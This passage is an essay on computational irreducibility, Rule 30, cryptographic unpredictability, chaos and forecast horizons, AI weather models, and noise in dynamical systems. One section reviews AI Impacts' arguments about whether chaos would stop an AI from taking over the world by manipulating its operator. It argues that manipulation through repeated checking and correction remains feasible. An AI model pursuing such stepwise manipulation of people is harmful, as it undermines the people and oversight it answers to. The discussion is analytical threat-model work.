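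P-completeness matters most for parallel computers. A problem is in the class NC if a parallel computer can solve it in time that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's size, using a number of processors that grows polynomially. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC for any starting row. Each processor checks whether one starting cell counts towards the answer, and the processors then combine their results in pairs over about log t rounds. Most researchers believe that P and NC differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, no P-complete problem is in NC, so a polynomial number of processors can't shorten long runs of Rule 110 this much for every starting row.

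Neither P-completeness nor the belief that P differs from NC rules out smaller savings. A method that reduced t² updates to t<sup>1.5</sup>, for example, would still be a useful shortcut. The P-completeness result concerns starting rows that encode arbitrary computations, so it doesn't apply to the row with a single black cell.

### Rule 30 and its prizes

Rule 30 is Wolfram's favourite example of a simple rule with random-looking behaviour. At each step, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, or the opposite colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. When the rule starts from one black cell, the column running down from that cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with 1 for black, and nobody has found a pattern in it. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for predicting Rule 30 either.

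In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered prizes for answers to three questions about this column. He said he had wondered about these questions for more than 35 years. Each prize is $10,000 (Silicon UK, *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*). The questions are whether the column always remains non-periodic, whether black and white cells occur equally often on average, and whether computing the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n.

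All three still appear to be open. On the first, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column ever settles into a single colour if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. Under Rule 30, a column and everything to its right determine what lies to its left. If the centre column stayed white forever, the left half of the starting row would have to alternate between black and white without end, which would take infinitely many black cells. Part of this result was already known from work by Erica Jen in 1986. Condrey leaves open the next case, a column that ends up alternating between black and white.

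The second question has an answer for random starting rows. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if a fair coin decides the colour of every starting cell, the centre cell is black with probability exactly one half at every later step. The preprint's proof relies on a false lemma, but the result is true, because changing the colour of the starting cell n places to the left always changes the colour of the centre cell after n steps, and a fair coin decides that starting cell's colour. But the prize question is about one particular starting row, and an average over all starting rows doesn't settle what happens from that one.

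The third question comes closest to irreducibility, but even a "yes" would leave room for a large shortcut. Running the rule for n steps takes about n² updates, so when n is a million, a method that needed only n operations would reduce a trillion operations to a million. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple methods. Rule 90's digit test needs only two internal states, one for "fits so far" and one for "doesn't fit". A comparable machine that reads the digits of n, starting with the last, and returns the colour of Rule 30's nth centre cell would need at least 8,191 states, though a program of ordinary size could have far more.

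### Programs designed to be unpredictable

Cryptographers have better evidence of unpredictability than anyone has for Rule 30, and it covers typical inputs as well as the hardest ones. The evidence depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on nearly all inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

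A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small random seed into a much longer string of bits. Suppose a predictor is given the program and the first part of the string, but not the seed, and has to guess the next bit. Random guessing would be right half the time. If the generator is good, no polynomial-time predictor beats that by more than a negligible margin, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the seed length n grows. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed in 1999 how to build such a generator from any one-way function.

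A generator that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub proposed in the 1980s is simple enough to run by hand. It multiplies two primes, say 7 and 11, to get 77. It then repeatedly squares a number and takes the remainder after division by 77, outputting 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. Starting from 4 gives 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again, so this toy version repeats after four steps. But with primes hundreds of digits long, anyone who could predict the bits noticeably better than chance could also factor the product.

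So if factoring is hard, a few lines of code can generate output that no fast predictor can predict for typical seeds. Wolfram, however, assumes that the predictor knows the starting state. The same squaring rule also provides an example closer to his claim. In 1996, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed locking messages for a fixed time by making the key depend on the result of a long run of squarings from a known start. For anyone who doesn't know the primes, the fastest published method is to do the squarings one after another. Rivest set such a puzzle in 1999, with about 80 trillion squarings, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

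Someone who knows the two primes can skip nearly all of that work. After t steps, the number is the starting number raised to the power 2<sup>t</sup>, and knowing the primes lets you replace that enormous exponent with a small one that gives the same remainder. Nobody knows of a shortcut that works without the primes.

These programs are unpredictable because cryptographers worked hard to make them so. They show that short programs can be unpredictable on typical inputs, but not that programs written for other purposes usually are. Even programmers who want unpredictability often fail to achieve it. Many programming languages have come with random number generators whose output looks random, although an observer can work out all the later numbers from a few earlier ones.

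Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers think the answer is no but don't know where a proof should start. Candidate one-way functions may also be weaker than they look. In November 2026, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI laboratories hold unpublished results that break some of today's cryptography. He didn't know the details, and he said the results he was sure of fell far short of a fast factoring method. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA, the widely used encryption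 system that relies on factoring being hard.

### Hard problems that people solve anyway

Most claims that a problem is hard are about the worst case. In 3-SAT, for example, you get a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and have to decide whether some choice of values meets them all. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true." With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> choices. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Deciding whether a neural network can produce a given output is hard in the same worst-case sense.

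Yet chip designers and software engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables, and often get answers within minutes. A solver tries values for the variables, and whenever it runs into a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver in 2016 to prove that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². There are more than 10<sup>2,300</sup> colourings, and the solver eliminated them all in about two days on 800 processor cores. In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a solver to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other points inside it.

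The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of towns, has a similar history. Tabatabaei Ghomi repeats an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10<sup>62</sup> centuries to solve it for 100 towns. That estimate can only be true if the demon tries every route. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By May 2004 researchers had used about 85 years of processor time, spread over many machines, to prove that no shorter route exists.

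Such successes depend on structure in the problems that people care about. Solvers do badly on formulas that encode the task of reversing a good cipher, because cryptographers have tried to leave no structure to exploit. A claim about the "average case" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which inputs the average is over.

Experts can also be wrong about the worst case. Since 1999, many had accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which is that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time on the hardest formulas. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had found a faster method, as UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports. A proof assistant has checked the proof, and a group that includes two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis agreed to review it. The claimed method is still slower than polynomial time, so it wouldn't settle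 P versus NP or show that one-way functions don't exist. But if the proof is correct, people were wrong for 27 years to treat their failure to find a faster method as evidence that none existed.

AI companies have also claimed progress in proving that problems are hard. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, which is an algebraic analogue of the claim that P differs from NP. If human experts confirm these proofs, questions like the ones about Rule 30 may become answerable.

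### Does irreducible mean unpredictable?

Some philosophers have used irreducibility to explain emergence, where a system as a whole does things that people can't foresee even though they know all about its parts. Tabatabaei Ghomi discusses Mark Bedau, who calls a behaviour weakly emergent if nobody can derive it except by simulating the system. A pendulum's motion isn't weakly emergent, because a formula gives the pendulum's position at any time. The path of the ball in a pinball machine supposedly is. Bedau holds that nobody will ever discover a formula for the ball's path, because it is computationally irreducible.

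Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility rules out only prediction that covers every case, is perfectly precise, or extends indefinitely into the future. Someone who could nearly always predict where the ball will go to within a centimetre would not contradict any theorem. Bedau later specified that he meant accurate and complete derivation. But no scientist has ever predicted a physical system completely and with perfect accuracy, so by that standard everything in nature is emergent, even a pendulum. If Bedau lowers the standard, he can no longer appeal to irreducibility.

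This is convincing for pinball, but less so for computers. No one can measure a ball's position exactly, but a digital computer's state is exact, and people often need to know every bit of it. For example, a password check that is right about all but one character is useless. The highest standard also distinguishes between programs, since Rule 90 meets it and Rule 110 probably doesn't. Bedau could therefore keep his definition for computations, though he would have to find a computation that somebody has proved irreducible.

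Philippe Huneman adds to Bedau's definition that an emergent system must also show stable regularities at a larger scale, where coarse-graining has removed the irreducible detail. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks the most promising version of this requirement would make emergence a matter of degree, depending on how much detail one has to discard before prediction becomes possible. He doubts that anyone can measure this objectively. Paul Hovda tried to measure emergence by the amount of computation needed, but that amount depends on the formal language one uses to describe the system.

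Lower standards don't always make prediction easy. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that hard problems often have fast approximate solutions, and mentions an experiment in which even an amoeba found some. But for certain problems, a good approximation is as hard to find as an exact answer. In 3-SAT, choosing every value by tossing a coin meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. Håstad proved that if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed improvement on seven eighths, even when all the conditions can be met at once. And if one-way functions exist, no fast predictor without the seed can guess even 51% of a good generator's bits in the long run. This unpredictability follows from the one-way function, and irreducibility alone would not be enough to ensure it.

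## Chaos and the limits of measurement

Without the seed, people can't predict the next bit of a good pseudorandom generator. Nobody knows the exact starting state of the atmosphere either, or of anything else that has to be measured. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors soon change the outcome because they grow exponentially. How soon depends on how fast the errors grow and how small they were at the start.

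### How long a forecast lasts

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance δ<sub>0</sub> apart. As long as the distance stays small, it will be about δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup> after time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of the distance grows. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, the time the distance takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

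A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λT</sup> equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>)

Chaos is frustrating because the prediction horizon grows only logarithmically as the starting error shrinks. Making the error a thousand times smaller extends the horizon by only about seven Lyapunov times, and another thousandfold improvement adds about seven more.

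The logistic map, a simple example, replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), so 0.3 becomes 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. Each step multiplies a small error by the size of 4 − 8x. In the first six steps from 0.3, the factors are about 1.6, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95, 3.82 and 3.30. The third step shrinks the error, but all six together multiply it by about 65, close to 2<sup>6</sup> = 64. In the long run, small errors double each step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

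A starting error of 10<sup>−15</sup>, slightly more than a computer's rounding error, must grow by a factor of 10<sup>14</sup> to reach 0.1. That takes about 47 doublings, so at one doubling per step the forecast lasts about 47 steps. Each further correct decimal digit in the starting value extends the forecast by about 3.3 steps.

The map has a shortcut. If x is sin²(a) for some angle a, each step doubles the angle, so the value after n steps is sin²(2<sup>n</sup>a). This is the rule of doubling a number and dropping the whole part, applied to an angle. The formula gives the millionth value directly, but using it requires knowing a to about 300,000 decimal places.

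The formula also lets one predict how often x falls in a given range. From nearly every starting point, the angle spends equal time in equal parts of its range. x is below 0.1 when the angle is within 0.322 radians of a multiple of π, and such angles make up about 20.5% of the range. So a forecaster who cannot tell whether x will be below 0.1 at the thousandth step still knows that x will be below 0.1 about 20.5% of the time.

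### The solar system

Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, yet the solar system is chaotic. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. By his estimate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years.

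People planning a flight to Mars can ignore this chaos, so whether chaos limits prediction in practice depends on how the Lyapunov time compares with how far ahead one wants to predict.

Astronomers can estimate how likely various outcomes are even far beyond the horizon. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the solar system's next 5 billion years, with starting orbits for Mercury that differed by less than a metre. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became stretched enough for it to hit Venus or the Sun, but we can't tell whether its real orbit will.

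### Programs that learn chaotic systems

In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and colleagues reported a result that bears on whether a program trained on enough data can forecast further ahead than the formula allows. Many people found it surprising. The researchers recorded a computer simulation of a chaotic equation that describes, among other things, a flickering flame front. They then fed the recording into large networks with fixed random connections, known as reservoirs. They trained only the final layer, which estimates the next moment of the recording from the network's activity. To make a forecast, they fed each estimate back in as the next input, which is called a rollout.

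The forecasts matched the simulation for about eight Lyapunov times, although nobody had given the program the equation. An error grows by a factor of about 3,000 in that time. By the horizon formula, the forecasts therefore needed good but not extraordinary starting accuracy, with an error of about 1/3,000 of what the researchers would tolerate.

In 2025, Christof Schötz and Niklas Boers fitted polynomials to noise-free data from a system of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published in 1963. They calculated with 512 binary digits, or about 154 decimal digits. Their forecasts lasted between 32 and 105 Lyapunov times, depending on the set-up, compared with a previous best that they put at 13.

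Errors grow by a factor of about 4 × 10<sup>45</sup> over 105 Lyapunov times, so the starting state had to be correct to more than 45 decimal places. A simulation can supply that many digits, but the most precise measurements in physics, which use atomic clocks, are good to only 18 or 19. That precision would allow a forecast of only about 40 Lyapunov times, and a thermometer accurate to one part in a thousand would allow about seven.

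None of these programs violates the horizon formula. A forecasting program adds some error of its own at every step, and that error grows like any other. Better training can nearly eliminate this added error, as it did for Schötz and Boers, but it can't recover digits of the starting state that nobody measured.

### Lorenz and the two-week limit

Lorenz's 1963 paper showed that, in a system of three equations, two almost identical starting states soon evolve into very different ones. He concluded that if the atmosphere behaves similarly, precise forecasts of the distant future are impossible, because nobody can observe the weather exactly.

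His 1969 paper argued that forecasts have a time limit that better instruments can't remove. The horizon formula implies no such limit, because each halving of the starting error adds the same amount of forecast time. But the atmosphere has swirls of every size, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, an error takes about 0.63 times as long to spread from one size of swirl to the next when the swirls are half as big. Observing smaller and smaller swirls therefore adds less and less forecast time, and the total is limited because the sum 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … never exceeds about 2.7. Many researchers reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this finite limit, though others use it for any kind of chaos.

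The usual estimate of the limit on weather prediction is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. More detailed models give somewhat longer limits. In some models that simulate storm clouds directly, errors stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

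Real forecasts have improved steadily but remain well short of this. In 2015 Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. Errors of today's size double in about a day, so halving the starting error would add about one day of useful range.

The finite limit isn't yet the main obstacle. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) cites an estimate that it would become the main obstacle only if starting errors fell to 10–20% of their current size. Until then, the simple horizon formula describes the average forecast fairly well.

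### Do AI weather models have a butterfly effect?

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather now match or beat the best physics-based models on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Most of them forecast by rollout, in steps of 6 to 24 hours. If they had learned the physics of the atmosphere, tiny errors should grow as fast in them as in a physics-based model.

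Selz and Craig tested this on Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. They ran five forecasts from the weather of 26 June 2021, a day with many thunderstorms over North America. The starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. They did the same with ICON, a German physics-based model, and measured how far the winds in each model's five forecasts spread apart.

In ICON, the spread grew very rapidly within hours, then slowed to an ordinary rate after about two days. In Pangu-Weather, the variance of the winds grew only 3.1-fold in three days and ended about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Pangu-Weather behaved as if better observations could extend forecasts without limit.

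In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six AI models of very different designs. Some, including Pangu-Weather, again showed no fast growth. Others did, but the growth was spread evenly over the map, whereas in ICON it was concentrated where rain was falling. In two models, the growth disappeared when the researchers moved the calculation from graphics processors to ordinary ones, and they concluded that it was numerical noise. A researcher who had looked only at the growth rate might have concluded that these models simulate the butterfly effect.

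*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should, but the researchers report that the models reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for this poor early growth comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, the other three started with errors that were already as large as they could get, so there was no early growth to observe.

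*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the missing butterfly effect and the accuracy of the forecasts to coarse-graining, which here means that the training data leave out small and fast motions. A network trained on such data learns the average influence of the small swirls on the large ones but doesn't represent the small swirls themselves, so their errors can't grow and spread.

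They tested this on a simpler model, also by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 identical networks on data from it that varied in completeness. The networks trained on the most complete data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. In the latter networks, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about an eighth of its true value, so the horizon formula gives a horizon eight times as long for the same starting error. That longer horizon applies to the slower system the networks learned, not to the real one.

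Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much as they do in ICON, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

Coarse-graining may not account for all of that loss. A ten-day forecast takes 10 steps of 24 hours but 240 steps of one hour, and each step starts from the previous step's output, including its errors. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) shows that a weather network that reached a given day by rollout did worse than one that predicted the same day directly. After a single step, the rollout network's output looked realistic even to experts, but a simple classifier could be trained to distinguish the network's internal representation of that output from its representation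 of real data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This ought to be practically impossible, because small errors grow very quickly when a physical simulation runs in reverse. Yet one of their networks could recover the weather up to 6.5 days in the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This is further evidence that the networks have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. That smoothness helps them predict large-scale weather a week ahead, but it makes such networks poor evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is.

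### Good forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim nevertheless used such a network, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and looked up the weather that followed. They then adjusted each starting state, within roughly the usual measurement uncertainty, until GraphCast reproduced the following 14 days as closely as possible. The adjustments reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and they worked for all 732 starts.

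For 61 of the starts, Vonich and Hakim fitted the following 32 days instead. Forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern were then useful for 27.5 days by the standard measure, and detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days. They argued that these starting states couldn't exist if small errors made the weather unpredictable after two weeks.

But as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting states required knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. The adjusted states reduced the day-four error by 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

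A follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting state alone and instead fitted a separate small correction to the GraphCast network for each of 36 starting dates. Over ten days, adjusting the network reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. If adjusting either one works about equally well, we can't tell from a good fit which of them was wrong.

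They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this restriction, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Without it, the reductions were 79% and 14%. Most of the original improvement in GraphCast was therefore specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer predictability limit for the atmosphere, because they can't tell real correction from overfitting.

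*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) interprets the earlier result more favourably. It calculates a forecast horizon by dividing the information in the starting measurements by the rate at which chaos destroys it. It argues that the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere, while slow, large-scale patterns stay predictable for longer. This is plausible, but forecasts fitted to a known outcome are weak evidence for it. A better test would be to choose the starting states before anyone knows the outcome.

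### What no intelligence could foresee

The horizon formula includes the growth rate of errors, the starting error and the tolerated error, but not the forecaster's intelligence. A more intelligent forecaster may build better instruments or a better model, but with the same instruments and model, chaos limits everyone equally. It would limit both an advanced AI and the people trying to predict what the AI will do in a world they can't measure exactly.

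In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, calls it ridiculous to imagine an AI taking over the world by saying one carefully chosen sentence to its operator and setting off a long chain of events. Its reason is that something chaotic will happen along the chain that no intelligence could have predicted. An AI playing pinball would have the same problem. It couldn't plan beyond a few bounces, so it would have to win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

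It is less clear whether people are chaotic in this sense. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments at several scales and finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at nearly all of them. For example, neurons in the retina respond in a regular rhythm to a light that flashes a few times per second, but their response becomes chaotic above about 15 flashes per second. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical recordings of the whole brain show chaos or just noise, though recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic.

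AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons at under a second, and concludes that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second wherever the brain is chaotic. This mistakes the Lyapunov time for the prediction horizon. Weather errors that double every day have a Lyapunov time of about 1.4 days, yet forecasts are useful for more than nine days. A very accurate copy of a brain might also match the original for several Lyapunov times, but that would still be only seconds, so the mistake makes little practical difference.

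AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have stable statistics. People can also predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, since their brains work in similar ways. A dentist can be fairly sure where a patient will be at the time of an appointment three months away, without knowing anything about the patient's neurons.

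For this reason, I don't think chaos offers much protection against manipulation. AI Impacts suggests that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear, because an AI couldn't simulate a particular person and test messages on the copy. But con artists manage without such a simulation, by knowing what tends to work and adjusting to the victim's reactions.

Control is also easier than prediction. As AI Impacts points out, someone can steer a chaotic system by correcting it repeatedly, provided each correction comes before the error grows too large. Complete control of a brain would take precise signals inside it more than once a second, which is far-fetched, but getting a person to sign a contract takes much less. An AI that couldn't plan a long chain of events in advance might still reach its goal by checking and correcting at each stage.

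The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, because detailed prediction stops working. They conclude that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one. AI Impacts doubts this. Many things that people do badly, such as playing chess, aren't chaotic, and a more intelligent forecaster keeps some advantage even in chaotic systems. Chaos may reduce that advantage, but the horizon formula doesn't imply that it disappears.

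## How noise makes long-run behaviour computable

Chaos makes single events hard to forecast, but long-run frequencies often remain easy to predict, as in the logistic map. For some simple systems, however, no program can compute even the long-run frequencies. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2018, first appeared in 2012) that adding a small random disturbance at every step makes these frequencies computable, even though noise makes the next few steps harder to predict.

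An invariant measure is a distribution over the system's states that the rule leaves unchanged. It describes the long-run frequencies. If a huge number of copies of the system are distributed this way and 30% of them are in some region, 30% will also be in that region after the next step, though they may not be the same copies.

### A simple rule that defeats every program

*Dynamics and abstract computability* (Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas, 2009) gives an example that involves no chaos. It starts from a number τ between 0 and 1 that no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy, although a program can approach it from below. For instance, let the nth binary digit of τ be 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs stops, and 0 otherwise. We can start with every digit at 0, run all the programs side by side, and change a program's digit to 1 when it stops. This gives rising estimates τ<sub>1</sub>,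 τ<sub>2</sub>, τ<sub>3</sub>, … of τ, but we can't compute how close each one is, because that would let us solve the halting problem.

The rule replaces a number x with a weighted average: half the larger of x and τ<sub>1</sub>, plus a quarter of the larger of x and τ<sub>2</sub>, plus an eighth of the larger of x and τ<sub>3</sub>, and so on. A program can calculate this to any accuracy, because the later terms add very little. If x is below τ, some of the estimates are larger than x, so the rule increases x, but never past τ. If x is at or above τ, the rule leaves it unchanged.

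A number that starts at 0 therefore climbs towards τ, and its invariant measure puts all the probability on τ. No program can compute τ. Even after a million steps, we can't tell how much further the number will climb, because another program might still stop.

Galatolo and his colleagues also built a computable rule on a circle that has no computable invariant measure at all.

### The three theorems

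At each step of a noisy system, the rule sends the current state to a new one, and noise then moves the system to a random state nearby. The noise level ε is the typical size of this disturbance. Braverman and colleagues proved three theorems about noisy systems whose state spaces are bounded and have finitely many dimensions.

| Theorem | Conditions | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A program can compute the rule, and the noise is equally likely to land anywhere within ε | For all but countably many values of ε, a program can compute every invariant measure that isn't a mixture of simpler ones | No bound given |
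| B | A program can compute the rule in polynomial time, and the noisy system has only one invariant measure | A program can compute the measure to within any error α | Polynomial in 1/α |
| C | The noise follows a bell curve, and a program can calculate certain integrals of the rule in polynomial time | A program can compute the measure to within any error well below the noise level | Polynomial in the number of correct digits |

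The running times are for a fixed system and noise level. Under Theorem B, each extra decimal digit of precision can multiply the time by a constant such as 10 or 100. Under Theorem C, the number of digits must double to multiply the time by a constant.

Theorem A holds because noise limits how many different long-run behaviours a system can have. Without noise, the rule with the uncomputable resting point has infinitely many invariant measures, since it leaves every point from τ to 1 where it is. With noise, each long-run behaviour covers a stretch at least as wide as the noise, and the stretches for separate behaviours don't overlap. If the noise reaches 0.01 to either side, each stretch is at least 0.02 wide, so only about 50 fit between 0 and 1.

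A program can therefore look for regions that the system never leaves and that each allow only one long-run behaviour. Within a region, it lists enough candidate distributions that one must be close to the right answer. It applies one noisy step to each candidate and discards those that change noticeably, then repeats this with finer lists until all the remaining candidates are nearly the same. If a region had two right answers, the remaining candidates would never converge. The exceptions in Theorem A are noise levels at which the number of separate behaviours changes, because the program may then never distinguish two regions. Braverman and colleagues admit that this search is extremely inefficient.

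### A three-state example

Theorems B and C use the fact that noise gradually removes the influence of a system's starting state. A system with three states illustrates this. At each step, with probability 0.9, a rule sends state 1 to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to itself. Otherwise the system jumps to one of the three states with equal probability, so jumps alone give each state a probability of about 0.033.

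Only jumps lead to state 1, so its long-run share is about 3.3%. State 2 gets 3.3% from jumps plus nine tenths of state 1's share, or about 6.3% in all. State 3 gets the remaining 90.3%.

Where a jump lands doesn't depend on the state the system was in, so the starting state no longer matters after the first jump. The probability of going n steps without a jump is 0.9<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 1% after 44 steps. From then on, the choice of starting state changes the probability of any outcome by less than one percentage point, whatever the rule does between jumps. In this example the starting state stops mattering much sooner, because two steps without a jump lead to state 3 from anywhere. If state 3 led back to state 1 instead, the system would cycle through the states, and the starting state's influence after n steps would be exactly 0.9<sup>n</sup>.

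Braverman and colleagues prove a similar bound for systems with continuous states. The program in Theorem B divides the space into small cells, calculates the probability of moving between each pair of cells, and finds the shares that these probabilities leave unchanged. This is the three-state calculation with many more states. The amount of computation grows quickly because higher accuracy requires smaller cells. Dividing a ten-dimensional unit cube into cells 0.001 wide produces 10<sup>30</sup> cells, compared with a thousand for a line of length 1.

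The program in Theorem C needs less computation. Bell-shaped noise smooths the distribution, so a short formula can describe how the probability varies within each cell. The program can then keep the cells the same size and get more digits by adding terms to the formulas. The number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

All three theorems are about long-run frequencies and don't help predict a single run. In the three-state example, nobody can know when the next jump will come. Bell-shaped noise also removes many guarantees that something will never happen. Any disturbance has some chance, however small, of occurring, so the system will eventually enter every region of its space, including any that an engineer wants it to avoid. It will spend a nonzero share of its time there, which we can compute.

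### How much a noisy system can remember

Noise also limits how much a system can compute. In 2015, Braverman, Rojas and Jonathan Schneider proposed measuring this limit by the system's memory. Their paper *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) defines memory as the most information a system can carry from one step to the next. If a system cycles through three states without noise, its present state reveals the previous one exactly, which is about 1.58 bits of information. If the system jumps at random one time in ten, only about 1.16 bits survive each step.

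If a system's state is a number between 0 and 1, noise of size ε blurs together states that are closer than ε, leaving the system with a memory of roughly log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits. With noise of a thousandth, about a thousand states remain distinguishable, enough to store about ten bits.

Braverman and colleagues postulate that a physical system, even with unlimited time, can't compute anything that an ordinary computer with a similar amount of memory can't. "Similar" means that the computer's memory can be as large as a fixed power of the system's. They call this the space-bounded Church–Turing thesis, after the older thesis that a Turing machine can do any computation that a physical device can finish.

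*Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2018) proves that a program can calculate the long-run distribution of a one-dimensional system with bell-shaped noise and a rule that is easy to compute. The memory needed grows only as a power of log(1/ε) plus the logarithm of the number of digits wanted, where ε is the noise level. No program can do much better, because a noisy system can imitate a computer with about log(1/ε) bits of memory. The paper does not prove a similar result for all physical systems.

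The method computes the long-run frequencies without simulating every step. The general bound on how long such a system takes to settle down is around e<sup>1/ε²</sup> steps, which is about 10<sup>43</sup> for a noise level ε of 0.1, far too many to simulate. The program combines the effect of all the steps algebraically, by replacing an enormous power of the table of transition probabilities with a much shorter formula. It uses less memory than the program in Theorem C but takes longer to run.

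This weakens the argument from universality to unpredictability. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas cite Wolfram's 2002 book as an example of the view that systems able to imitate any computer can be analysed only by simulating them. A bounded system with noise can't imitate every computer, and we can find its long-run frequencies without simulating it. But those frequencies may still be impractical to compute, because the number of distinguishable states doubles with each bit of memory. A system with 10 bits has about a thousand states, and one with 1,000 bits has about 10<sup>301</sup>.

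### Does uncomputability ever survive noise?

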